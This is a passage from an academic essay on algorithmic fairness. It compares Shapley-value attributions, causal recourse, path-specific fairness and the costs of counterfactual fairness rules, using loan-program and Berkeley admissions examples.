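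Switching to the conditional version doesn't prevent manipulation, and Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. If the lender in the coin example added a third input that copied X, the conditional version would split the 0.5 three ways. A's credit would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, again with no change in any decision.

The marginal version, which resembles an all-else-equal test, suits the question of whether a lender used sex. A causal version, which resembles an adjusted test, suits the question of whether sex affected the outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that any paper reporting Shapley values name the version it used. Naming it matters because popular software now uses the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). People may also find explanations that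 assume independence easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a version that treats every missing input as independent of all the others.

### The loan programs explained two ways

The choice of version reverses the conclusion about the two loan programs. For example, both programs refuse an applicant in their sixties with a score of 7. The table shows how much of each refusal is attributed to age and how much to score, using Teuber and Beckert's causal model.

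| Program | Marginal: age | Marginal: score | Age first: age | Age first: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 0 | −0.29 | +0.11 | −0.40 |
| Age-adjusted | −0.36 | −0.04 | 0 | −0.40 |

The marginal version attributes none of the refusal to age under the score-only program and most of it to age under the age-adjusted program. When age comes first, as the causal order requires, its attribution is zero under the age-adjusted program. Under the score-only program, age then counts in the applicant's favour, even though the lender refused them.

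That last result follows from how age's credit is calculated. When age comes first, its credit is the approval rate of the applicant's age group minus the overall rate. Under the score-only program, this is 40% minus 29% for older applicants and 21% minus 29% for younger ones. The difference between the two credits is the 19-point gap in approval rates, so the causal-order version is a test of demographic parity here.

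It can therefore miss a program's use of group, just as demographic parity can. The earlier program that accepts people only when g = u approves half of each group but would reverse its decision if anyone's group changed. If the group comes first, the group gets no credit and u gets all of it. If both orders count, each gets 0.25. Heskes and colleagues use a program with the same structure to criticise the causal-order version, because the credits change when an analyst declares one input a cause of the other, even if the supposed influence has zero strength. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives further examples of counter-intuitive credits.

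The main practical advantage of the causal-order version is that it needs only partial causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data. They assumed that age, sex, race and native country causally precede the other inputs, such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a relatively small conditional Shapley value, but with this ordering it had the largest value of any input. It accounted for roughly 3% of the network's accuracy, mostly because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

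An analyst can also use the order to measure what an attribute adds once another input is known. Frye and colleagues invented two sets of university admissions records. In the first, the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men, and the rates were 64% and 36%. When gender was revealed after department, it received no credit in the first case but still received some in the second, where the network had learned to use gender as a clue to the missing referrals. However, the same procedure would clear the score-only loan program if the lender put score before age.

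Attributions can also vary between models trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that if a proxy and a harmless input are strongly correlated and about equally important, a Shapley audit of one trained model flags the proxy only about half the time. Which input looks more important depends on the random numbers used in training. The paper recommends averaging the attributions over many trained models. The average would be a more stable description of the training method, but an applicant's decision comes from just one of those models.

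### When a zero attribution settles the matter

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor can check a linear model's fairness from the protected attribute's Shapley values alone if all the inputs, including that attribute, are independent. An input's Shapley value is then its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. If the attribute's Shapley values are zero for everyone, its weight must be zero, and a model that ignores the attribute satisfies demographic parity under independence, as shown earlier.

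The result fails when the inputs are linked. Suppose X1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected attribute is X2 = X1², and the model's prediction is X1. The two groups have X2 = 1 and X2 = 4. The marginal version gives X2 a value of zero because the model doesn't use it. The conditional version also gives zero because knowing someone's group leaves the average prediction at 0.

But the predictions are −1 or 1 in one group and −2 or 2 in the other. A lender that approved applicants with predictions of 2 or more would accept half of the second group and nobody in the first. Even the causal-order version misses this difference, because X2 affects only the spread of the predictions and Shapley values compare averages. An analyst would find the difference by applying either the conditional or the causal-order version to the lender's yes-or-no decision instead of the prediction.

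Mougan and colleagues propose a different test, which they call equal treatment. It requires the whole set of a person's Shapley values to be statistically independent of their group. To check this, an auditor takes three steps:

1. Calculate the Shapley values of the unprotected inputs for a sample of people.
2. Train a second program, the inspector, to guess each person's group from those values.
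3. Test the inspector on new people. If it does better than chance, the model fails.

Equal treatment implies demographic parity, because a person's Shapley values add up to their prediction minus the average. The converse is false. Suppose a model adds two inputs, and one group gains on the first what it loses on the second, while the other group does the reverse. Both groups can have the same distribution of totals, but the inspector could still tell them apart. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes such a model as subjecting the groups to different decision logic.

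That description seems too strong, since the model applies the same sum to everyone and the groups differ only in their inputs. For a linear model with marginal Shapley values, the test amounts to checking whether the inputs the model uses are jointly independent of the group. The test is useful for finding proxies but is a very demanding standard for fairness.

The test also penalises corrections such as the age adjustment. Both loan programs fail it under the causal model, but the age-adjusted program fails by more. Using marginal Shapley values, an inspector could rank a random older applicant above a random younger one 59% of the time for the score-only program and 100% of the time for the age-adjusted program, compared with 50% by chance. In the age-adjusted program, for example, a score of 8 or more receives a credit of 0.66 for an older applicant and 0.56 for a younger one, so the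 credit reveals the applicant's age group. The equal treatment test therefore favours the score-only program, as the independence analysis did, although only the age-adjusted program has equal approval rates.

Mougan and colleagues tried the test on American census data, using a model that predicts income and comparing pairs of racial groups. The inspector distinguished the groups better from the Shapley values than a similar program did from the predictions alone, and education was a major reason. Some improvement was inevitable, since a set of Shapley values contains more information than their sum. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) tests criteria such as demographic parity more directly, by applying Shapley values to rates for whole groups and dividing any gap among the inputs.

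### Advice that ignores side effects

Recourse means the changes a rejected person could make to obtain a favourable decision. Software usually looks for the easiest change, such as "earn $3,000 more". Many such tools make the independently manipulable features assumption, which is that an applicant can change one input without affecting the others.

This assumption differs from statistical independence. Two inputs with a common cause are correlated, but a person might still be able to change one without affecting the other. The assumption can hold even if the protected attribute influences all the inputs, as long as the inputs don't influence one another.

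Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a simple example of how the assumption fails. A lender approves a loan if income minus spending is at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is 0.5 short, and can change only their income. If spending stayed the same, they would need to earn 0.5 more. But suppose spending rises by α for every extra unit of income. After a rise of δ, the lender's measure is

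(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) = 0.5 + (1 − α)δ,

which reaches 1 when δ = 0.5/(1 − α). Plečko and colleagues have a sign wrong in their version of the equation, which makes spending fall as income rises, but their solution is correct.

Suppose α is 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in another. The usual advice would be the same for two applicants with identical finances, and an auditor who relied on it would see equal burdens.

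| Extra spending per unit of income (α) | Rise in income needed | Lender's measure after a rise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (assumed by the usual advice) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | no rise is enough | 0.5 |

The second group's true burden is four times the first group's, and the lender would again refuse applicants from either group who followed the advice. If the lender rewarded savings and people saved part of any extra income, the usual advice would instead overstate the change applicants need to make.

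Whether the difference is unfair depends on why spending rises. Someone who loses childcare support as their income grows has a stronger complaint than someone who chooses a more expensive car. An applicant who can control their spending has an easier option, because cutting it by 0.5 would be enough in either group.

Even a correct causal model can't guarantee approval, because an applicant's circumstances can change between applications. Plečko and colleagues compare recourse to retaking an exam after two weeks, when the student's ability is much the same but their sleep and stress may not be. In their loan model, spending also has a random part, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If it stays the same, the rises in the table are exactly enough. If it is completely redrawn, the applicant with an α of 0.2 has only a 62% chance of approval after a rise of 0.625. The applicant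 with an α of 0.8 has a 38% chance after a rise of 2.5, because they had been spending less than usual for their income and might not continue to do so.

The lender's program may also change. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in credit-scoring models, advice that was once valid stopped working significantly more often for minority groups.

### Comparing burdens between groups

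The first work on fair recourse, by Gupta and colleagues in 2019, compared how far rejected people in each group were from approval. It ignored causal links between inputs. von Kügelgen and colleagues carried out the first causal study, and compared three measures:

- **Distance gap:** the largest difference between groups in rejected people's average distance from approval, assuming independently manipulable features.
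- **Cost gap:** the same comparison, using the cost of the cheapest action that would work once its effects on other inputs are included.
- **Individual gap:** the largest difference, for any one person, between their cost and the cost they would have faced in another group.

*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that averages among rejected people can hide differences in how often a lender rejects each group. Under the score-only loan program, rejected younger applicants fall short by 4.8 points on average and rejected older applicants by 3.8, so the younger group's burden is 26% higher. If approved applicants count as zero points short, the averages across all applicants are 3.8 for the younger group and 2.3 for the older group, and the younger group's burden is 65% higher. Under the age-adjusted program, the two groups have equal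 averages on each measure.

A program can be counterfactually fair and still have unequal recourse. In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, incomes in both groups are normally distributed around the lender's cut-off, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 2 in the other. The lender approves half of each group. Changing someone's group would double or halve their distance from the cut-off but never move them across it, so no decision would change. Yet rejected people fall short by 0.8 on average in the first group and 1.6 in the second. In their coin example from the earlier section, recourse takes the same effort on average in both groups, but the effort required of each individual would change with their group.

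Von Kügelgen and colleagues then ran simulations with a two-valued protected attribute and three other inputs. They trained each classifier on 500 simulated records and calculated recourse for 50 rejected people from each group. The table shows results for four versions of the support vector machine, a common type of classifier, on data with nonlinear causal links.

| Information used by the program | Accuracy | Distance gap | Cost gap | Individual gap |
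|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs except the attribute | 91.0% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.64 |
| All inputs, trained to equalise distances | 90.3% | 0.37 | 0.02 | 1.64 |
| Only inputs the attribute does not influence | 62.0% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Those inputs plus background variables | 90.1% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0 |

An auditor who looked only at the distance gap would choose the program in the first row, although someone's cost under it would change by 1.64 if they belonged to the other group, a large change given that each input has a standard deviation of about 1. The individual gap is the maximum over 100 people, so it would normally exceed a difference between averages, but the last two rows show that it can be zero. The last program is also highly accurate, but only because the researchers gave it the true background variables, which a real lender would have to estimate.

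Their real-data case used the Adult census dataset, which has more than 45,000 records. They trained a program to predict high income without using sex, age or nationality, then calculated recourse for ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of the eight combinations of those attributes. They assumed the borrowed causal graph described earlier, in which education and marital status affect type of employer, occupation and working hours.

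The distance gap was 0.89 and the cost gap was 33.32. A married woman aged 38 or over, who was not a US national and worked 25 hours a week without pay, had the largest individual gap. Her lowest-cost recourse was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. The researchers calculated that if she had been a man under 38, the cost would have been 6.2 with US nationality and 64.2 without it. In the model, the US man had some college education, and the recommended recourse was a professional degree. The other man had only a high-school education, and the recommendation was self-employment and a 92-hour week.

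The cost of 64.2 is almost exactly the increase in the second man's weekly hours, from 27.8 to 92. The measure appears to count one extra hour of work a week about the same as one step up in education, so years of study for a professional degree add only about 6. A different scale could shrink the gap or even reverse it, so these numbers don't show that recourse would be ten times harder for the second man. The finding that changing nationality changed the kind of advice is more reliable, though it also depends on the assumed graph.

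Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that governments could sometimes reduce unequal burdens by changing people's circumstances instead of the program. In the example where incomes vary more in one group, no cut-off would equalise the burdens unless the lender approved everyone or nobody. They propose paying 1.5 to each person in that group whose income is more than 1.5 below the cut-off. The payment wouldn't lift anyone over the cut-off, so no lending decisions would change, but the difference in average shortfall between the groups would drop from 0.80 to about 0.12.

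## Which causal paths make a decision unfair

A lender and a regulator could agree on every equation in the causal model of age, income and postal code and still disagree about which loan program is fair. For example, if the borrower's home is collateral for the loan, the lender has a reason to consider postal code even though age influences it.

### Holding a permitted input fixed

Age can affect the decision along two paths in this model. The direct path exists only in the age-adjusted program, which reads the applicant's age. The indirect path, from age to postal code to score, exists in both programs. Counterfactual fairness counts both paths, while path-specific fairness counts only those judged objectionable.

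Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, define the condition in a form equivalent to

E[D(Π, g′) | W] = E[D | W].

D is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise, and Π is the set of objectionable paths. D(Π, g′) is the decision a person would have received if their group had changed to g′ along those paths and stayed the same along all others. W is some or all of the information about each person. The condition requires D and D(Π, g′) to have the same average among people who share W. If Π contains every path and W contains every input, the condition is counterfactual fairness.

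To calculate D(Π, g′), the analyst works through the variables from causes to effects. The analyst computes each variable using the changed value of a cause if the arrow from that cause lies on an objectionable path, and the actual value otherwise. In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both directly and through preparation for college. An admissions committee might accept the effect of race through preparation but object to its effect through access to test coaching. The analyst would then recalculate the test score from the opportunities the applicant would have had in another group and their actual preparation.

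If the lender may use postal code, the analyst changes the applicant's age and holds the postal code at its actual value. Teuber and Beckert point out that when the postal code could change with age, the applicant in their fifties with an income of 3 and a postal code of 2 could have had a code of 5 when older, and therefore a score of 8 and a loan. With the code held at 2, the score is 5 at any age and both programs refuse the loan. The score-only program now never changes its decision, so its spread is 0. The age-adjusted program changes its decision for everyone who scores 6 or 7, which gives it a spread of 0.19 and reverses the ranking again.

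The table adds a third case, in which only the indirect path is objectionable. It uses the same independent draws of postal codes as the original calculation, with 40% of applicants aged 60 or over.

| Objectionable paths | Spread, score-only | Spread, age-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Direct use of age | 0 | 0.19 |
| Through postal code | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The age-adjusted program ranks ahead only when the analysis counts both paths. Its lower threshold for younger applicants uses the direct effect of age to counteract the indirect one, and an analyst who examines either path alone can't see this. Examining only one path could also mislead a college that wants to permit affirmative action. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a committee that considers race directly for this purpose while guarding against biased tests. If the analyst labels only the path through test scores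 as objectionable, the committee's correction for the bias doesn't count in its favor.

The analyst must also permit a path entirely or not at all. A better address may add some value as collateral without justifying a full point of credit score per rank. But once the analyst permits the path, the lender could give postal code any weight and still have a spread of 0. The collateral argument also wouldn't apply to an unsecured loan, even if the lender used the same score.

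### Berkeley admissions

The best-known dispute over a permitted path concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. In a 1975 paper, Peter Bickel and two colleagues reported no significant difference between the sexes within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

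Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 36% of women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the overall admission rates are 44% for men and 34% for women, close to Berkeley's actual rates. According to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bickel and colleagues attributed the overall gap to societal biases and found "no pattern of discrimination on the part of the admissions committee."

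Under this conclusion, the path from sex to department to admission is acceptable, and only the direct path from sex to admission is unfair. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the direct path as different treatment of two people with the same qualifications who apply to the same department. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) explains that the path through department counts as fair if we assume applicants chose their departments freely.

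That assumption is debatable. If schools discourage girls from mathematics, a woman's later choice of department partly reflects that discouragement. The university doesn't run the schools, but it does help decide how many places each department offers, and departments with few places per applicant are hard to get into. Even if every applicant chose freely, someone could still ask why the university offered fewer places per applicant in the subjects that women preferred.

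Someone must decide which causal paths are unfair before software can remove their effects. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) describes a test on records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, altered to add direct discrimination against women. The researchers decided in advance that the effect of sex through department was acceptable, and they removed the direct effect. The corrected model predicted admissions with 67.1% accuracy, close to the target of 67.9%.

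Even if the path through department is permitted, comparing Berkeley applicants within departments can mislead if something unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection and gave state of residence as an example. Ability could have the same effect. Suppose a department admits 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones. Half of the male applicants are strong, compared with 75% of the female applicants, because weaker women are less likely to apply. Without discrimination, the department would admit 40% of the men and 50% of the women. If it cut every woman's chance by 10 percentage points, it would admit 40% of each, and the equal rates would hide the discrimination.

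*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for hidden causes of this kind, assuming that they don't also affect the applicant's sex, and tests whether the records could have arisen without direct discrimination. If sex has no direct effect, each applicant's hidden traits determine whether a given department would admit or reject them. Among all female applicants, the share who apply to that department and get in can't exceed the share of all applicants whom it would admit. Among all male applicants, the share who apply there and don't get in can't exceed the share of all applicants whom it would reject. Every applicant is someone the department would either admit or reject, but not both, so the two observed shares can't add up to more than 100%. The same limit applies with the sexes swapped.

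Records from the six largest departments passed this test in all of a million simulated draws from the estimated distribution, so the paper calls the fairness of the admissions undecidable from the available data. The test is also so lenient that passing it does not rule out discrimination, though passing is not evidence of discrimination either. For example, a department that attracted 30% of all men and 30% of all women could admit every man and reject every woman, and the two shares would add up to only 60%.

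### The argument against assuming independence

The case against analyses that assume independent inputs can be put as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a decision is fair depends on what a person's protected attribute does to their outcome.
2. The attribute affects the outcome partly through other inputs.
3. An analysis that assumes the attribute and the other inputs are independent leaves out those effects.
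4. Such an analysis can therefore misjudge fairness.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that at least some of the omitted effects are objectionable. If collateral justifies the whole effect of postal code, the independence analysis ranks the two loan programs correctly. For these programs, assuming independence gives the same result as permitting every indirect path, but without requiring anyone to justify that choice.

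### Like treatment and earlier injustice

Many people would reject the first premise because they think a fair rule treats people with similar inputs alike, whatever caused those inputs. The score-only program meets this standard, but the age-adjusted program doesn't, and its results can be hard to defend to the person refused. Suppose two applicants live in postal code 3. One is in their fifties, with an income of 3 and a score of 6, and the other is in their sixties, with an income of 4 and a score of 7. The age-adjusted program approves the younger applicant and refuses the older one, who has a higher income.

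One reply is that "like" needs a definition. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that choosing whom to compare with a complainant involves a normative claim about what counts as similar, as in Clara's tenure case. The same recorded input can also mean different things in different groups. In the car insurance example, a man and a woman with equally powerful cars are not equally aggressive drivers, so treating them alike ignores a difference in risk. This reply is persuasive when an input is a distorted measure of something else, but it doesn't apply to the two applicants in postal code 3. Their incomes and addresses are known, and there is no reason in the model to think the younger one is a better risk.

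A different reply accepts that the inputs are accurate. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that there is a reason against an action if it would compound an earlier injustice. One of her examples is an insurer that charges victims of domestic violence more because they are likely to make more claims. The prediction may be correct, but the insurer uses the wrong done to these people as a ground for making them worse off. A strong enough justification could outweigh this reason.

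This explains how a decision-maker can act wrongly without causing the original disadvantage. Kusner and colleagues observe that ignoring a protected attribute can perpetuate unfairness, and Álvarez and Ruggieri similarly regard a program that has to use biased inputs as continuing the bias. Hellman's principle adds a reason for the lender to care about continuing a bias that others created.

The principle has little force in the loan example. If older people live in better districts because they have had longer to save, nobody has wronged the young. But suppose the attribute is race, and housing segregation produced the same difference in postal codes. The equations, spreads and approval rates would be the same, but a lender who refused people because of their address would be compounding an injustice. A causal model shows that the attribute influences postal code, but not whether that influence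 was wrong.

The principle also doesn't settle how the lender should respond. The age-adjusted program lowers the threshold for everyone under 60, whether or not their address disadvantaged them. The equivalent correction for race would help some people whom segregation had not harmed, but not a white applicant whose savings were low because an employer had cheated them. Someone who took compounding injustice seriously might prefer to base the correction on the injustice itself, but a lender would rarely have that information.

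### Is race or sex a separate cause?

The second premise is that the protected attribute is separate from the inputs it affects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake for attributes such as sex and race. They dispute modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one causal link in a model and leave everything else the same. Path-specific fairness depends on modularity because it requires changing a person's sex along one path while holding it fixed along another.

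They use religion to illustrate the problem. Suppose a model has one variable for being Catholic and others for attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that if every Catholic started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would still mean what it does now and have the same other effects. But these practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock.

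Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same claim about sex and mathematics. They argue that part of what sex means as a social status is that more men apply to mathematics departments and that people associate mathematics with men. On this view, department choice in the Berkeley case is not simply an effect of sex that an analyst can permit or forbid.

Their argument for this view starts from what makes discrimination wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational, and perhaps unkind, but most people wouldn't put this in the same category as sex discrimination. It would belong in that category if society steered people with attached earlobes away from certain careers and treated them as less suited to certain subjects. A model that reduces sex to a bodily trait, without its social patterns, therefore leaves out the reason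 for protecting it.

This critique casts doubt on the proposed remedy, a causal model with race as one of its variables. It doesn't justify assuming independent inputs instead, because an analysis that changes a person's race and leaves every other input alone separates race from the rest of their life even more sharply. The critique has much less force for age in years, because living in a particular postal code isn't part of being a certain age.

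Defenders of causal analysis have tried to find something more limited that an experiment can change. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, discuss three attempts and find problems with each:

- **Perception:** Greiner and Rubin (2011) study the effect of a decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change with a name on a résumé. But if race partly consists in names and education, perceptions of race are bound up with perceptions of those things too.
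- **Components:** Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", so that an experiment can change one stick at a time. Kohler-Hausmann objects that changing one could alter how the others fit together. For example, if researchers flooded a city with résumés from people called Jamal, employers' ideas about the name might change.
- **Signals:** Weinberger (2022) holds that names signal race without being part of it, so an experimenter can change the signal separately. To answer the whole critique, he would have to treat education, class and social subordination as signals too. That would leave race as little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view that the critics reject.

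The second and third replies still seem adequate for a narrow experiment. Swapping names on a few hundred résumés is unlikely to change what race means in a city, and the experiment shows that employers respond to the names. The objections matter more when an analyst models a whole society and asks how a person's education, address and income would have differed if they had been another race.

Mossé and colleagues propose using two models at different levels of detail. They compare race to the colour of an object that a trained bird pecks at. The bird pecks because the object is red, and also because it is crimson, but red and crimson are not separate, competing causes. Similarly, the detailed model could contain a person's name, appearance, ancestry and schooling, while the simpler one summarises them in a single variable for race. Modularity has to hold only within each model, so it is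 no longer a problem that nobody can change race without changing its components.

The summary works only if different ways of making the same change in race have roughly the same effect. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé might reduce a candidate's chance of an interview far more than replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. There would then be no single effect of race to report, and the analyst would have to decide how to combine the two effects. Mossé and colleagues think whether a stable effect exists is largely an empirical question. Their proposal shows that constructivism about race is compatible with causal models, but not that any particular model of race is a good one.

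It also leaves open what to hold fixed. Their example is *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority of the US Supreme Court held fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to. They compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and concluded that the firing was sex discrimination. The dissenters held fixed his being gay and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, and the facts about the firing could not determine which comparison to make.

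Álvarez and Ruggieri argue in reply to the critics that a properly specified causal model, like an adjusted test, changes the other inputs to reflect a change in the protected attribute. This answers the complaint that all-else-equal tests ignore how race shapes a person's life. But their model still treats race as a separate cause of the other inputs, so the deeper objection remains.

The dispute affects whether the lender's collateral defence makes sense. If living in a segregated district is part of what race is in some city, a program that uses postal code uses part of the applicant's race, and an analyst could not change race while holding postal code fixed. The lender could still argue that collateral justifies using postal code, but it would be defending the use of race rather than of a neutral input that race influences.

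### Independence at a different point in the model

One objection to the third premise is that an analysis can assume independence and still include the indirect effects. Teuber and Beckert do this when they assume that age is independent of the background variables rather than of the score.

The premise therefore has to mean that the protected attribute is independent of the inputs the program reads. The assumption about background variables is more reasonable, but it can also be false, as with the family that moved to the mining town.

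### The cost of causal fairness rules

Even if an independence analysis misjudges fairness in the causal sense, a decision-maker might not want a program that is fair in that sense. Nilforoshan and colleagues show how high the price can be. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with limited places. One racial group had fewer educational opportunities, and therefore lower average preparation and test scores. They considered decision-makers who all want more graduates and either favour racial diversity or are neutral about it, but who give diversity different weights. Write r(x) for the chance that an applicant with inputs x would graduate if admitted. The value of admitting that applicant is

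u(x) = r(x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is from the disadvantaged group, otherwise 0),

where λ is 0 or more and differs between decision-makers. For every causal definition they tested, some other policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Every decision-maker with a positive λ would have preferred it, and so would those who cared only about graduation. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because it forced the college to admit people by lottery.

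Counterfactual fairness leads to a lottery because of what it requires for the applicant with the highest chance of admission. This applicant's chance must equal the average chance across all the profiles they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every profile in it has the maximum. So if any test score is possible in the counterfactual, everyone in the other group must have that same maximum chance. Repeating the argument from that group shows that everyone in the first group must have it too.

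The theorem behind this argument assumes a finite number of possible profiles, all of which occur, and compares people using all of their inputs. It also assumes that a person's counterfactual could be any profile in the other group with the same values for the inputs that the attribute doesn't affect. Under these conditions, counterfactually fair decisions can depend only on those unaffected inputs. The college example has none, which is why it results in a lottery. The loan model with independent draws meets the conditions if we divide applicants into under 60 and 60 or over. Income is the only unaffected input, so a counterfactually fair lender could use only income.

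The result does not hold if changing the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same amount. A program can then satisfy counterfactual fairness by setting thresholds that differ by that amount. The age-adjusted program does this when people keep the same relative position in both ranges of postal codes. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be rare in practice.

They also say that path-specific fairness requires the same lottery when only the path through test scores is objectionable. This seems too strong. In their own worked calculation, the committee still sees the applicant's actual race, so a policy with a different lottery for each race would also satisfy the definition. That policy would still ignore test scores, so the practical objection remains.

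A second theorem covers path-specific fairness more generally, including cases where no lottery is necessary. Its conditions are:

- The decision-makers agree about which applicants are worth admitting at all and about how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how much to favour one group over another.
- Each group can include applicants worth admitting, and places are limited.
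- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, both for their actual profile and across their counterfactual profiles, so no large cluster of applicants has exactly the same value.
- W divides people into a finite number of categories, and at least two of these can contain members of every group.

Under these conditions, for almost every possible population, there is another policy that uses no more places and that every decision-maker would prefer. The exceptions are as rare as a randomly thrown dart landing exactly on a given line. The proof first shows that a policy can have no such alternative only if it sets a threshold for each group and admits the most valuable applicants in that group. The fairness condition in one category then fixes how the thresholds are related. The condition in a second category would normally require a different relationship, so both can hold only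 by coincidence.

The theorem is about the preferences of decision-makers, not those of applicants. It doesn't show that every applicant, or every group, would be worse off under a causal fairness rule. An applicant with a low test score, for example, would do better in a lottery. But the simulation shows that a rule meant to protect a disadvantaged group can lead the college to admit fewer members of that group than it could have.

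The theorem also leaves out anyone who cares about fair treatment for its own sake. Its decision-makers add up the value of each admitted student, so they can't object to a policy because race influenced who got in. Someone who did object might accept fewer graduates to remove that influence. The preferred policies can also require a different threshold for each race, which the law may forbid.

None of this shows that assuming independence gives the right verdict. The theorems apply when a decision-maker must satisfy a causal definition exactly, whereas comparing the two loan programs only shows which has the smaller spread. A lender could use the spread to measure how much age affects its decisions and correct the part it can't justify, without basing every loan on income alone.
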